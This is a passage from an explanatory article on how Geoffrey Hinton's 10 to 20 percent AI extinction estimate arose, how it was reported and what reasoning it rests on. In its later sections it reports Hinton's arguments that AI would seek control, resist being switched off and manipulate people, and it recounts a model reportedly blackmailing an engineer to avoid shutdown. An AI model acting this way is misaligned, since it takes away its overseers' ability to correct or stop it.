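# Geoffrey Hinton's 10 to 20 percent estimate of AI extinction risk: its origin, basis and later use

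## Who Hinton is and what a probability of extinction measures

Geoffrey Hinton is a British-Canadian computer scientist whose research on artificial neural networks underlies most present-day artificial intelligence (AI). Since 2023 he has publicly warned that AI may escape human control, and journalists widely quote him as saying there is a 10 to 20 percent chance that it will wipe out humanity. The figure comes from interviews, the best known of which was broadcast in December 2024. Hinton called it a guess and said it was lower than his own view because colleagues thought the risk was smaller.

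A number spoken in an interview needs more care than one printed in a paper, because the speaker rarely defines the event or gives a method, and listeners fill in both. Its meaning can change further as people repeat it. David Spiegelhalter, a statistician at Cambridge, gives an example in Scientific American's *Probability Probably Doesn’t Exist*. In 1961 President Kennedy asked his military chiefs to appraise a CIA plan to invade Cuba, and they put its chance of success at 30 percent. The report that reached Kennedy had "a fair chance" instead of the number. The Bay of Pigs invasion went ahead and failed. People repeating Hinton's figure have mostly done the opposite, keeping the number and leaving out the words that qualified it.

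### Hinton's work and prizes

Hinton began his career as an outsider in AI. He took a degree in experimental psychology at Cambridge in 1970 and began graduate work on AI at Edinburgh in 1972, when most of his field had given up on neural networks. A neural network is a program made of many simple units, loosely modelled on brain cells. Training strengthens or weakens the connections between them. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert had published a book on an early version, the perceptron, and many readers concluded that such devices were nonsense. "People thought I was just completely crazy to be working on neural nets," Hinton recalled in Communications of the ACM's *Neural Net Worth*.

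Hinton continued his work on neural networks at Carnegie Mellon University, where he was on the faculty from 1982 to 1987 and co-wrote an influential paper on backpropagation, the method by which most such networks still learn. The program measures the error in its output, works backward through the layers to find how much each connection contributed, and adjusts the connections accordingly. Hinton has credited the basic idea to one of his co-authors, David Rumelhart. Neural networks gained wide acceptance only in 2012, when Hinton and two students won ImageNet, a contest in recognising objects in photographs, by a large margin. Improvements by Hinton and his students in Toronto halved error rates for object recognition, according to Spice (2019), in *Hinton Shares 2019 Turing Award for Deep Learning*. From 2013 he worked half-time for Google, as he notes in a short biography on his University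 of Toronto page.

Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award, the main prize in computer science, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun for making deep neural networks (those with many layers) a critical part of computing. At the time, he told Communications of the ACM that he worried about the misuse of autonomous weapons, and he did not mention extinction.

Hinton left Google in May 2023, writing on Twitter that he wanted to "talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this impacts Google" and that the company had acted very responsibly. DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) reports that he had believed AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. In another interview from the same days, reported by Fortune (2023), he said he had "suddenly switched" his views and now thought AI systems were very close to human intelligence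 and likely to go far past it.

In October 2024, Hinton shared the Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield of Princeton. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) awarded it for "foundational discoveries and inventions that enable machine learning with artificial neural networks". Hopfield's network stores patterns. Each arrangement of its units has an energy, as in a physicist's description of a magnetic material, and the stored patterns have low energy. Given a damaged image, the network changes its units step by step to lower the energy until it settles on the stored image most like it. Hinton built on this using statistical physics, the study of systems with very many similar parts. In the 1980s, he and colleagues including Terrence Sejnowski invented the Boltzmann machine, which learns what is characteristic of a kind of data. Training adjusts its connections until it tends to produce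 patterns like the training examples, and it can then sort images or generate new ones.

Both prizes reward discoveries about how machines learn. They are good reasons to listen to Hinton on what neural networks can do and how fast they are improving, which is a large part of the argument about extinction. The rest of the argument concerns what companies, governments and the machines themselves will do over decades, and neither committee judged him on that. His own account of 2023 also shows that someone at the centre of a field can misjudge its pace for years and later admit it.

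### What a complete estimate has to state

People who discuss AI risk informally call estimates like Hinton's P(doom), pronounced "p-doom". It means a person's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, with P the mathematical notation for probability. The term seems to come from a 2009 comment on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI, and it reached newspapers in 2023. In *Stop talking about p(doom)*, Isaac King (2024) argued that people trying to reduce the risk should drop the term because different speakers mean different things by it. It can mean the chance that AI kills everyone within five to ten years, or within 80 to 200 years, or the chance that everyone dies shortly after someone builds superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly everything), and King counted about ten other meanings.

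Knowing the event, the time horizon, any conditions, and whose belief it is removes most of this ambiguity. Suppose a scientist says on the radio that "there is a 10 percent chance" of AI doom.

The event might be extinction, which is the death of all humans. It might be an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control that humans cannot take back, whether or not humans survive. Or it might be an existential catastrophe, which covers extinction and any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Takeover and extinction can each happen without the other. People could live on for centuries under AI systems they cannot remove, and a terrorist could use an obedient AI to design a virus that kills everyone. Since every extinction is an existential catastrophe, existential catastrophe is at least as probable as extinction, and may be much more probable. In 2023 Paul Christiano, a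 researcher who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, gave two estimates that a reporter could quote as his P(doom). He put the chance of AI takeover at about 20 percent, and the chance that humanity would have irreversibly damaged its future within ten years of building powerful AI at about 50 percent.

The time horizon is the period within which the event is supposed to happen. If the scientist means 10 percent within ten years, and the danger is the same every year, the annual risk is about 1 percent. If she means 10 percent within a century, the annual risk is about 0.1 percent. At the higher annual rate, the risk over a century would be roughly 65 percent. If she gives no horizon, readers can't tell which of these she means.

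Conditions matter as much. The scientist may mean 10 percent if someone builds superintelligence, or 10 percent taking everything into account, including the chance that nobody does. The two are related by a standard rule, in which the upright bar means "given that":

P(extinction) = P(built) × P(extinction | built) + P(not built) × P(extinction | not built)

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50 percent chance that someone will build superintelligence this century, and that AI will not kill everyone otherwise. If she means a 10 percent risk of extinction once superintelligence is built, the overall risk is 5 percent. If 10 percent is already her overall figure, she must think that building superintelligence would carry a 20 percent risk. Many public warnings also depend on a less obvious condition, "if we carry on as we are". A speaker who hopes people will heed her warning may expect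 the true risk to end up lower than the number she gives.

Finally, a stated probability can leave unclear whose belief it is. "There is a 10 percent chance" sounds like a report on the world, as "there is a 10 percent slope" is. But the scientist may be giving her own judgement, her impression of what her colleagues think, or a blend of the two, and each deserves a different response from a listener.

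### Frequencies and degrees of belief

Why it matters whose estimate a probability is depends on the kind of probability. An airline passenger can estimate the chance of a crash by dividing the number of crashes over some years by the number of flights. The result is a relative frequency, which two people who distrust each other can both check. Some philosophers have held that probability is simply this kind of frequency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* sets out the main difficulties with that view, two of which apply to extinction.

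One is known as the problem of the single case. A coin tossed exactly once has a frequency of heads of either 0 or 1, however fair it is. Human history also happens only once. AI has not caused human extinction so far, so the frequency is zero, but nobody on either side of the argument thinks that settles the question. Richard von Mises, a strict frequentist, accepted the consequence and held that "probability of death" has no meaning for an individual person. On his view, Hinton's figure would have no meaning either.

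The other difficulty is choosing a reference class, the group of cases to count. The encyclopedia's example is a philosopher's chance of living to 80, which depends on whether one counts men, non-smokers, or philosophy professors with two vowels in their surname. The choice is much harder for superintelligence. One could count past inventions, none of which has killed everyone, or species that met a more capable competitor, many of which have died out, and there is no agreed way to choose between them. The blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that counting the deaths AI has caused so far does not help much, because there are too few to show a trend, and a trend would describe today's systems rather than the future ones that people fear.

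The remaining interpretation is probability as a degree of belief, meaning how confident a particular person is. The classic way to make this precise is through betting. Your degree of belief in an event is 10 percent if 10 pence is the price at which you would as readily buy as sell a ticket that pays £1 if the event occurs. No winner could collect on a bet on extinction, so the usual solution is to ask only what price you would consider fair, whether or not you would actually trade. Betting also gives one possible meaning to a range. Someone who would buy at up to 10 pence, would sell only at 20 or more, and would do neither in between has an imprecise belief of 10 to 20 percent. In conversation, though, "10 to 20 percent" may just be a loose way of saying "about 15".

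A person's degrees of belief have to be consistent with one another. Someone who rated extinction as more likely than existential catastrophe, which includes extinction, would accept a set of bets that lost money whatever happened. But a person can put the probability of extinction at 1 percent or 60 percent and still be consistent.

Spiegelhalter thinks nearly all probabilities are personal in this way, including those in weather forecasts and drug trials. He flips a coin, looks at it, covers it, and asks his audience for "your" probability of heads, not "the" probability. The coin has already landed, so the only uncertainty left is the audience's. He draws on a line by the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, "probability does not exist". Costa (2026), in *What De Finetti Really Meant When He Said “Probability Does Not Exist”*, objects that readers often mistake this for a denial of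 probability altogether, when de Finetti denied only that it is an objective property of the world. On either reading, it is reasonable to hold a personal probability, but it is not a measurement. Whether anyone else should adopt it depends on how good the person holding it is at forming such beliefs.

### How forecasters are checked

We can check a weather forecaster's probabilities by taking all the days on which she gave a 70 percent chance of rain and counting how many were wet. If the share is close to 70 percent, and the same holds for her 10 and 90 percent forecasts, she is well calibrated. A scoring rule makes the comparison more precise. The most common one squares the gap between each forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not) and averages the results over many forecasts, so lower scores are better. Both methods test a forecaster's judgement over a long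 run of cases and cannot test a single forecast.

A forecast of human extinction provides only one case to score, and if extinction happens, nobody will be left to score it. If humanity survives past the deadline, a forecaster who said 10 percent scores 0.01, one who said 20 percent scores 0.04, and one who said zero gets a perfect 0, even if humanity survived by luck. Survival would also be little evidence for either of the first two forecasts over the other, since they gave it chances of 90 and 80 percent. When the forecast covers decades, the result would come too late to be useful. Forecasters can be tested on related questions that resolve sooner, such as when AI will reach some level of skill, but doing well on those is at best indirect evidence of good judgement about extinction.

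People often do well to adopt an expert's probability as their own. If the local forecaster gives rain a 10 percent chance, most people sensibly do the same. Philosophers write this rule as P(A | pr(A) = x) = x, which means that if the expert's probability for A is x, mine is x too. The forecaster has earned this trust with thousands of checked forecasts. Hinton has no comparable record, which weakens the case for adopting his figure. A listener who does so is relying on his knowledge of neural networks and on his arguments.

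### Independent impressions and all-things-considered estimates

Experts also borrow from one another. An independent impression is what a person would believe from their own reasoning, before adjusting for the fact that others disagree. It can include other people's reasons, if the person has heard them and finds them good, but not the mere fact that those people hold their views. An all-things-considered estimate is the probability the person holds after also weighing other people's opinions. The distinction developed on the blog Overcoming Bias, where a commenter complained that there was no accepted term for each person's opinion before they factored in everyone else's, according to *Independent impression*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum. The writer Gregory Lewis later drew the same distinction between "credence by my lights" and "credence all things considered".

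For example, an engineer might inspect a bridge and calculate a 40 percent chance that it is unsafe. Four colleagues who have studied the same drawings each say 5 percent. She knows they are competent and can find no mistake in their work or hers, so she tells the city 15 percent. Her independent impression is still 40 percent, but her all-things-considered estimate is 15 percent. She could honestly report either number, but the second is the sensible one to act on.

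Mistaking one figure for the other can distort an average. Suppose a city official averages the five opinions. If he uses the engineer's own 40 percent and her four colleagues' estimates of 5 percent each, he gets 12 percent. If he uses the 15 percent she announced instead of her 40, he gets 7 percent, because her colleagues' doubts are counted twice, once in their own figures and once in hers.

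## What Hinton said from 2023 to December 2024

In March 2023, while Hinton still worked at Google, a CBS reporter asked him to put a number on the risk, and he joked instead of giving one. By the end of 2024 he had given several figures in interviews, each for the probability of a different event. Newspapers were reporting that he had raised his estimate of the chance of human extinction, although he had answered "Not really" when a BBC interviewer asked whether his view had changed.

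### The CBS interview of March 2023

CBS published its interview with Hinton on 25 March 2023. A reader's transcript in *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote* shows that the reporter, Brook Silva-Braga, led up to the subject of extinction gradually. He first asked whether AI might take off too fast for people to be ready, and Hinton said this concerned him a bit. Until quite recently Hinton had expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years, but he now thought it might take 20 years or less. Silva-Braga asked whether five years was a silly guess. Hinton would not completely rule it out, though a few years earlier he would have said "no way". Silva-Braga then raised the fear that nobody knows what a system much smarter than people would do. Hinton said this worried him "a bit" too, but almost immediately turned to politics. He was not confident that President Putin would use AI to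 help people, and he thought Putin would use autonomous lethal weapons straight away if he had them.

Silva-Braga then asked for the chances of AI "just wiping out humanity", telling Hinton that he could laugh the question off or leave it unanswered. Hinton said the chance was somewhere between "naught percent and 100 percent". He laughed and added, "I think it's not inconceivable. That's all I'll say." He said that if people were sensible, they would try to develop AI so that it did not wipe them out, but he worried about a political system in which "it needs everybody to be sensible".

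The joke conveyed nothing, since every probability lies between 0 and 100 percent. "Not inconceivable" conveyed only slightly more, because a person could say it of an even chance or of one in a million. Silva-Braga had named the event, so it was clear what the answer referred to, unlike in most of the later exchanges. Neither man mentioned a time horizon. Hinton added the condition that people act sensibly, but he seemed to doubt that they would.

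News articles soon quoted "not inconceivable" on its own, and the transcriber posted the longer passage to give the phrase its context. The transcriber considered the interview weak evidence of what Hinton believed. Hinton seemed more worried about bad actors misusing AI than about well-meaning developers losing control of it, and he might or might not have put the risk above 1 percent. He might also have had a figure in mind and kept it off the record, or he might not yet have made up his mind, which would fit the sudden change of view he described a few weeks later.

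### Warnings without a number

Hinton used stronger language after he left Google in May 2023. According to Fortune (2023), he told Reuters that he was "in the camp that thinks this is an existential risk" and that it was close enough that people should already be working very hard on it. He did not want to stop the research. More than 1,100 people, including Elon Musk, had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in advanced AI development, but Hinton called a pause "utterly unrealistic". Calling AI an existential risk does not imply that he thought the danger likely, and "close enough" does not specify a time horizon.

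In the same month he spoke at EmTech Digital, a conference run by MIT Technology Review, where he found some hope in everyone facing the same threat. MIT Sloan reported him as saying that if people allowed AI to take over, "it will be bad for all of us", and so rival countries ought to be able to cooperate on stopping it. That remark was about a takeover, but he also talked about extinction, calling it "quite conceivable" that humanity is a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence. He had given CBS the same answer in almost the same words.

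Hinton's most alarming statement from this period is conditional. In *Rage Against the Machine*, a Toronto Life profile of him, he said, "I don't think there's any chance of us maintaining control if they want control." This puts the probability that people lose control, given that AI systems want it, close to 100 percent. He didn't say how likely AI systems are to want control, so his overall estimate of a takeover could be anywhere from tiny to near certain. A reader who forgets the last four words of the quotation would think he was predicting a takeover outright.

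By October he was describing how people might lose control of AI, predicting that a rogue system would learn to manipulate them into not switching it off (Hogg, 2023, *Rogue AI will learn to ‘manipulate people’ to stop it from being switched off*). He had also told Reuters that AI had become a bigger threat than climate change. He gave no probability for either danger in that comparison, and few people think climate change is likely to kill everyone, so he may have been comparing their urgency more than their chance of causing extinction.

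### Where the 10 percent came from

By late 2024, interviewers and journalists were treating 10 percent as Hinton's established position, but sources disagree on when he adopted it. Longterm Wiki, an online reference work on AI risk, reports that when he left Google in May 2023, he put the probability of extinction within 5 to 20 years at 10 percent. A news story of 28 December 2024, *‘Godfather of AI’ issues new warning to humanity* (2024), dates the figure to a year earlier, which would be around the end of 2023. Other newspapers that week wrote only that he had "previously" said 10 percent.

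The time frame also varies. PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI, publishes well-known people's estimates in its *List of p(doom) values*. In October 2024, Hinton's entry described the event as AI that would "wipe out humanity in the next 20 years". Two months later, most newspapers gave a time frame of 30 years.

None of these accounts quotes Hinton's first statement of the 10 percent figure or identifies where he made it. Readers therefore cannot tell from them which event he meant, over what period, or whether he made the figure conditional on something, such as governments failing to regulate AI.

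May 2023 looks too early. Hinton's remarks quoted above from that month contain no figure, and the wiki's "5 to 20 years" is the span he gave a year later for a different event, so its editors may have combined two statements. The end of 2023 is more plausible, because he spent part of that autumn arguing publicly about how large the risk was. VentureBeat reported on the dispute, which was largely on X. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google's AI research group Google Brain, had told the Australian Financial Review that big technology companies were lying about some AI risks to bring on strict regulation and shut out competitors. Yann LeCun, Hinton's fellow Turing laureate and then chief AI scientist at Meta, sided with Ng but thought some technology leaders were sincerely worried and wrong. Hinton replied to Ng and to one of LeCun's posts.

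People who argue over whether a risk is serious or negligible tend to ask each other for numbers, so Hinton may have given a figure in this exchange. That would fit the report that he said 10 percent about a year before December 2024. But this evidence is only circumstantial, and the sentence in which he would have given the figure is still missing.

### Even odds for different events

In 2024 Hinton also began to speak of even odds. The best-known instance is an interview with the BBC's Newsnight, which The Asia Business Daily's *'AI Daebu' Hinton* dates to 19 May. He said that governments were unwilling to restrain the military use of AI, and that companies racing to release products might not "put enough effort into safety". According to The Namibian's *We’ll need universal basic income*, he guessed there was "a probability of half" that, between five and 20 years from then, people would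 have to "confront the problem of AI trying to take over". The article describes the result as an "extinction-level threat".

This is a more careful statement than it looks. Hinton gave a horizon, and he called the estimate a guess. The event is an attempt at takeover, or perhaps only the need to deal with one. An attempt can fail, and a successful takeover can leave people alive. His even odds are therefore compatible with a much lower probability of extinction. Suppose for simplicity that AI could cause extinction only through an attempted takeover, and that the same period applies to both. Then

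P(extinction) = P(attempt) × P(extinction | attempt)

Hinton's two estimates are compatible. If there is a 50 percent chance that an AI system tries to take control, an overall extinction risk of 10 percent means that one attempt in five would end in extinction, and a risk of 20 percent means two in five. Most of the doubt would then be about what happens after the attempt.

TechSpot quotes Hinton on why he expected such systems fairly soon. His method was to compare AI with what it had been five years earlier, then "take the difference and propagate it forwards". Extrapolating capability this way may help predict when machines will be able to attempt a takeover, but not whether they will try or whether people will stop them.

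On 14 June he again gave even odds, this time that AI would become smarter than people (BNN Bloomberg, *'50-50 chance' that AI outsmarts humanity, Geoffrey Hinton says*, 2024). Many researchers who dismiss the danger of extinction would have agreed with that estimate or given a higher one.

Two weeks later METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, published a question-and-answer session in which Hinton put the existential threat at 10 to 20 percent. He had lowered the figure to allow for the opinions of others. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page of quotations on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes his own estimate of the risk as "more than 50 percent". After that summer, Hinton's statements involving "50 percent" covered AI outsmarting people, AI trying to take over, and AI as an existential threat, and readers could easily mistake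 them for one estimate.

Hinton had already given the 10 to 20 percent range at the METR session, six months before the BBC interview that made it famous.

### The Today interview

Each year between Christmas and New Year, guest editors run some editions of Today, BBC Radio 4's morning news programme. Sajid Javid, a former chancellor of the exchequer (Britain's finance minister), was one of the guest editors in 2024. He made AI the key theme of his programme, according to BBC Radio 4's *Bonus*, a podcast episode in which he discussed it.

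The interview almost certainly went out on the morning of Friday 27 December, although reports disagree about the day. The story that dates the 10 percent to a year earlier puts it on Thursday, which would be 26 December, while Julia Conley, writing for the news site Common Dreams, puts it on Friday. The BBC's advance line-up, *Olympian Laura Kenny to guest edit Radio 4's Today*, supports Conley. It lists Javid as guest editor on Friday, with items on the benefits and risks of AI, and the adventurer Dwayne Fields on Thursday, with items on homelessness and volunteering. The schedule could have changed, but Javid took part in the conversation with Hinton, and the Guardian published its report on 27 December.

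The interviewer reminded Hinton of his one-in-ten estimate and asked whether he had changed his analysis of a possible AI apocalypse. "Not really, 10% to 20%," he replied. Javid remarked, "you're going up". "If anything," Hinton said. "You see, we've never had to deal with things more intelligent than ourselves before."

In his first answer, "Not really" means that nothing much had changed, but 10 to 20 percent is not the same as one in ten. He may have regarded both figures as the same rough guess and thought the range was the more honest way to put it. He may have raised his estimate slightly and thought the change too small to mention. Or he may have been repeating the answer he had given since at least June, in which case the interviewer's figure was out of date and "Not really" was correct. The METR session makes this last explanation the most likely.

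Anchoring, the influence of a number already mentioned on a person's own estimate, cannot explain much of Hinton's answer, because he had arrived at the same range half a year earlier. It could still have had some effect, since the interviewer had just mentioned one in ten.

He then asked how many cases there are of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. According to NDTV, an Indian news broadcaster, he knew of very few, and the only real example he could think of was a baby and its mother. He said evolution had "put a lot of work into" letting the baby control her. The argument is that babies have this control because natural selection shaped mothers to respond to them, and nothing has yet shaped AI systems to respond to people in that way. He then asked listeners to imagine themselves beside a three-year-old, and said "we'll be three-year-olds" compared with AI.

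Both comparisons are about control, so they support a prediction of AI takeover much more directly than one of extinction. Adults control three-year-olds almost completely and usually look after them. Predicting extinction also requires an argument that the AI systems in charge would have some reason to kill people or would not care enough to keep them alive. Hinton has made such arguments elsewhere, but not in the quoted part of this interview.

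Hinton also said in the conversation that AI was developing "very, very fast, much faster than I expected". He found it a "very scary thought" that experts in the field expected systems smarter than people within about 20 years. He argued that companies pursuing profit would not make AI safe if left to themselves, and that only government regulation could force them to do more research on safety.

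### Whose words were "extinction" and "30 years"

Nearly every report of the interview says Hinton predicted a 10 to 20 percent chance of human extinction within 30 years, but the words those reports quote from him include neither "extinction" nor "30 years". NDTV, for example, quotes only "10% to 20%" and gives the event and the period in its own words. Hinton was reportedly asked about a potential "AI apocalypse", a reporter's paraphrase that could mean extinction, takeover or some other disaster.

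The reports may still be right. The interviewer was asking about an existing estimate, and someone who answers a question about an earlier forecast normally accepts its terms. If the original 10 percent was for extinction within 30 years, Hinton probably meant that too. But the original is missing, and accounts of it variously give the time frame as 30 years, 20 years, or 5 to 20 years. The quotations show at most that he gave a 10 to 20 percent chance of an AI catastrophe that someone else had described.

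The following table sets out the record up to that point.

| Date | Venue | Number | Event | Time horizon | Qualifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 March 2023 | CBS | None; "naught percent and 100 percent" | AI wiping out humanity (reporter's words) | None | A joke; "not inconceivable" |
| May 2023 | Reuters | None | "Existential risk" | None; "close enough" to need work now | "I'm in the camp that thinks" |
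| Uncertain; perhaps late 2023 | Original not found | 10% | Extinction, in later accounts | 5 to 20, 20 or 30 years, depending on the account | Unknown |
| May 2024 | BBC Newsnight | 50% | Having to confront AI that is trying to take over | 5 to 20 years | "My guess" |
| 14 June 2024 | BNN Bloomberg | 50% | AI becoming smarter than people | None in the headline | None in the headline |
| June 2024 | METR question-and-answer session | 10 to 20% | The existential threat from AI | None in the quoted words | Lowered to allow for other people's opinions |
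| 27 December 2024 | BBC Radio 4, Today | 10 to 20% | Extinction, in reporters' words | 30 years, in reporters' words | "Not really"; "If anything" |

### How "not really" became an upward revision

The Guardian reported in its headline on 27 December that the "godfather of AI" had shortened the odds of the technology wiping out humanity. Bookmakers shorten the odds on an outcome when they decide it is more likely, so readers would have gathered that Hinton had reconsidered and raised his estimate. The article quoted both of his replies, and a careful reader could have seen from them that the headline was a simplification.

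To get the headline from the conversation, a reporter had to treat "10% to 20%" as a change from the older 10 percent. That meant taking the interviewer's one in ten as Hinton's previous estimate, although he had already given the higher range in June. It also meant giving more weight to his later reply, "If anything", which responded to someone else's comment, than to "Not really", his answer to a direct question about whether he had changed his mind.

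Macao News opened its story with Hinton shortening the odds and "saying the technology is developing 'much faster' than expected", which reads as though the speed were his reason for the new number. In NDTV's account, he made the remark about speed while arguing for government regulation. The reason he gave directly after "If anything" was that people have never dealt with anything more intelligent than themselves. That was equally true in 2023, so it could explain why he was worried but not why he would have become more worried.

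Other outlets went further. NDTV printed "Not really", but only after calling the range "an increase from his earlier prediction". It also presented Javid's comment as a question about whether the odds had risen, which makes Hinton's reply sound more deliberate than it was. Macao News left out the lower figure. It reported that Hinton had "upped his previous prediction" to as much as 20 percent, and later that there was as much as a one-in-five chance of catastrophe within three decades. Someone who read only that article could reasonably conclude that his estimate had doubled.

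Some accounts made a subtler change by reporting that the danger itself was growing. Conley began by writing that Hinton believed "chances are growing that AI could wipe out humanity". The Greek news site Proto Thema reported on 30 December that he had warned that the chances of extinction had increased. An estimate can rise because the world has become more dangerous, or because the person making it has learned that it was more dangerous all along. Javid's remark was about Hinton's estimate, but these reports turned it into a claim about the world and made it sound as though Hinton had measured a change in 2024.

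The English version of Proto Thema's story puts Hinton's answer in quotation marks but changes the wording to "Not particularly, 10% to 20%", probably because somebody translated it into Greek and back. The article also describes the event as extinction in one sentence and as "catastrophic consequences" in the next, though many catastrophes would leave most people alive.

### Whether the headline was fair

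The Guardian has a reasonable case. Javid told Hinton that he was going up, and Hinton did not object. His "if anything" ordinarily means that any change has been in the direction just mentioned, and he could have said that he had been giving the same range for months. The range also suggests an increase, since its midpoint is 15 percent and nobody who still believed exactly 10 percent would choose 10 as the lower bound. Everything else he said that morning was in the same spirit. A headline has room for about a dozen words, and "roughly unchanged, perhaps slightly higher" would have been a strange way to present an interview in which a new Nobel laureate sounded so alarmed.

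But "shortens odds" means that Hinton raised his estimate, and he did not do so in the exchange. He first denied any real change, then answered a comment with a hedge instead of disputing it. The June session is even stronger evidence against the phrase. If he did raise his figure from 10 percent to 10 to 20 percent, he had done so at least six months before 27 December. The estimate he gave that day was not new, though it reached a larger audience.

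A longer time period could account for the whole increase. The original 10 percent may have covered 20 years, as PauseAI's description suggests, and the December figure 30 years, as newspapers reported. If the danger is the same every year, a 10 percent risk over 20 years is equivalent to about 15 percent over 30, the middle of the range he gave on Today. If the danger is greater in later years, when AI systems are more capable, the increase would be larger. Hinton could therefore have accurately answered "Not really" while giving a higher number.

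## How Hinton arrived at 10 to 20 percent

Hinton gave his clearest explanation of the range in a question-and-answer session with METR, which posted the video online on 27 June 2024. About 38 minutes in, he said of the existential threat, "I actually think that the risk is more than 50%". He said he doesn't give that figure because other people think the risk is lower, and that a plausible figure allowing for "the opinions of everybody I know" would be 10 to 20 percent. He added that people had a good chance of surviving but needed to think very hard about how.

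In the terms used in section one, the higher number is close to an independent impression and the lower one to an all-things-considered estimate. His own reasoning had therefore led him to a risk of at least 50 percent, while the top of the range he gave in public was 20 percent.

It is less clear whether Hinton believed the higher or the lower figure. If he had fully accepted his colleagues' doubts, he would no longer have thought the risk was above 50 percent, and would have said only that his own reasoning pointed there. But he said "I actually think" when he gave the higher figure. He may have been speaking loosely. Or he may still have believed the higher figure and offered 10 to 20 percent out of modesty, as a summary of other people's opinions that he did not share. He seemed to be recommending the lower figure when he called it "plausible", which slightly favours the view that he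 was speaking loosely.

People who quote the remark often keep only half of it. The page of expert quotations on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies prints the sentence about 50 percent but not the range that follows. Another page on the same site, *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, gives the higher figure as Hinton's independent personal assessment of the odds of AI "killing us all". "Independent" is fair, but "killing us all" is narrower than Hinton's own phrase, "the existential threat", which could include a takeover that left people alive. Some newspapers print only the 10 to 20 percent range and omit the higher figure.

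### Why his own estimate was so high

Hinton has never published a derivation of the higher figure, but he has given his reasons in several talks and interviews before and after the METR session.

Hinton's central argument concerns subgoals, the intermediate steps a system takes to reach the goal it was given. Unlike humans, AI systems have no built-in drives such as finding food and staying alive. But in May 2023, according to Brown, in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, Hinton worried that people would let AI systems create their own subgoals. Such a system would quickly find that "getting more control is a very good subgoal", since control helps with nearly any other goal. In a 2025 interview with the journalist Nicholas Thompson, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), he compared this to a traveller going from Switzerland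 to North America, who has to reach an airport although nobody gave her that goal. Staying switched on is a similar subgoal, because a system that has been turned off cannot finish its task. Hinton began to call this a self-preservation instinct, then corrected himself and said the system would work out that it needed to stay on.

Hinton argues that AI could also use manipulation to stop people from switching it off. He thinks it could learn to manipulate from every novel ever written and from Machiavelli. Brown quotes him as saying that even if such systems cannot pull levers themselves, "they can certainly get us to pull levers".

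He also thinks digital minds have an advantage over brains. Many copies of one neural network can run on different machines, each learning from different data, and then share what they have learned by combining the changes to their connections. A physicist has to spend years explaining quantum mechanics to pass it on. Hinton told the podcaster Steven Bartlett in June 2025 that this comparison changed his mind about the danger, according to a transcript from The Singju Post (2025). Another reason, which he gave on the Today programme, is that there are hardly any cases of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one.

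Together the reasons form a chain of four steps: someone builds AI more capable than people, it seeks control, it succeeds, and the result is an existential catastrophe. The probabilities multiply, so for the four steps to give more than 50 percent, they must average at least 84 percent each (0.84 to the fourth power is about 0.5). Hinton's estimate therefore requires a good deal of confidence in every step, unless he thought there were other routes to disaster.

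His arguments are strongest on the middle links, where he explains why a capable system might seek control and how it might get it. He does not show how much control it would seek, or whether training could give it other aims that outweighed the benefit of more control. On the last link, he said in 2023 that AI might keep people around for a while to run the power stations, "but after that, maybe not". That explains why people might stop being useful, but not why an AI system would then kill them or let them die.

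Hinton now uses one piece of evidence that cannot have contributed to the 2024 figure. A year after the METR session, he told Thompson that a language model had decided to blackmail the engineer who was going to turn it off, and that nobody had trained it to do so.

Hinton also gave Bartlett reasons for hope. He said that people still make these systems and are "pretty ingenious", and that with enough research they may find a way to build AI that never wants to harm them. In that interview he based the 10 to 20 percent on this hope and on gut feeling, and didn't mention that he had lowered it to reflect his colleagues' views. The two accounts can be reconciled if his colleagues are optimistic mostly because of human ingenuity. But they explain the number differently, and Hinton may not have had a settled explanation.

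Because of this hope, the number also depends on what people do. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* warns against single probabilities for this reason. A person may give a high figure because she thinks nobody could prevent the catastrophe, or because she thinks people could prevent it but won't, and the two views call for very different responses. Hinton's figure must include a guess about how much safety research governments and companies will pay for.

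### The people whose opinions he counted

Hinton has not listed the people he meant by "everybody I know", but he named one person at each end of the range to Bartlett. Yann LeCun, once a postdoctoral researcher under Hinton, thinks people will always be in control because they build the machines and will build them to be obedient. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned about superintelligence for more than two decades and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, thinks it will wipe everyone out. Hinton called both positions extreme. He said that if he had to bet, he would put the probability somewhere in between, but that he didn't know where.

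LeCun puts the risk at less than 0.01 percent, lower than the chance of an asteroid wiping people out, according to TechRadar's April 2024 article *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity*. AI Opinions' *What's the risk of AI causing human extinction?* quotes him as writing on X in October 2023 that the risk was "considerably less than most other potential causes of human extinction" because people "have agency in this". Thompson, who had interviewed LeCun the day before speaking to Hinton, passed on a fuller version of LeCun's argument, which was that language models learn mostly from text, have no model of the world, cannot plan, and would have bad intentions only if designers put them there.

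At the METR session, Hinton gave Yudkowsky's confidence as 99.999 percent. That number is rejected on the website for Yudkowsky's book as an "insane degree of confidence". Hinton may have been exaggerating for effect. If he used the figure to form his own estimate, one of his inputs was wrong, which would matter a great deal under some methods of combining opinions.

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton, said in 2023 that he put the chance of AI turning out catastrophic at about 20 percent. That figure matches the top of Hinton's range. Hinton's circle therefore includes people who are seriously worried as well as people who are not.

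These people were answering different questions, LeCun about extinction and Bengio about catastrophe. Hinton's range has also been attached to more than one event. TechSpot reported in spring 2025 that he gave 10 to 20 percent for AI taking control from humans. A colleague who thinks extinction very unlikely may think takeover fairly likely, so anyone who lowers an estimate of takeover because colleagues doubt extinction has adjusted too far.

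### The pull of a number already mentioned
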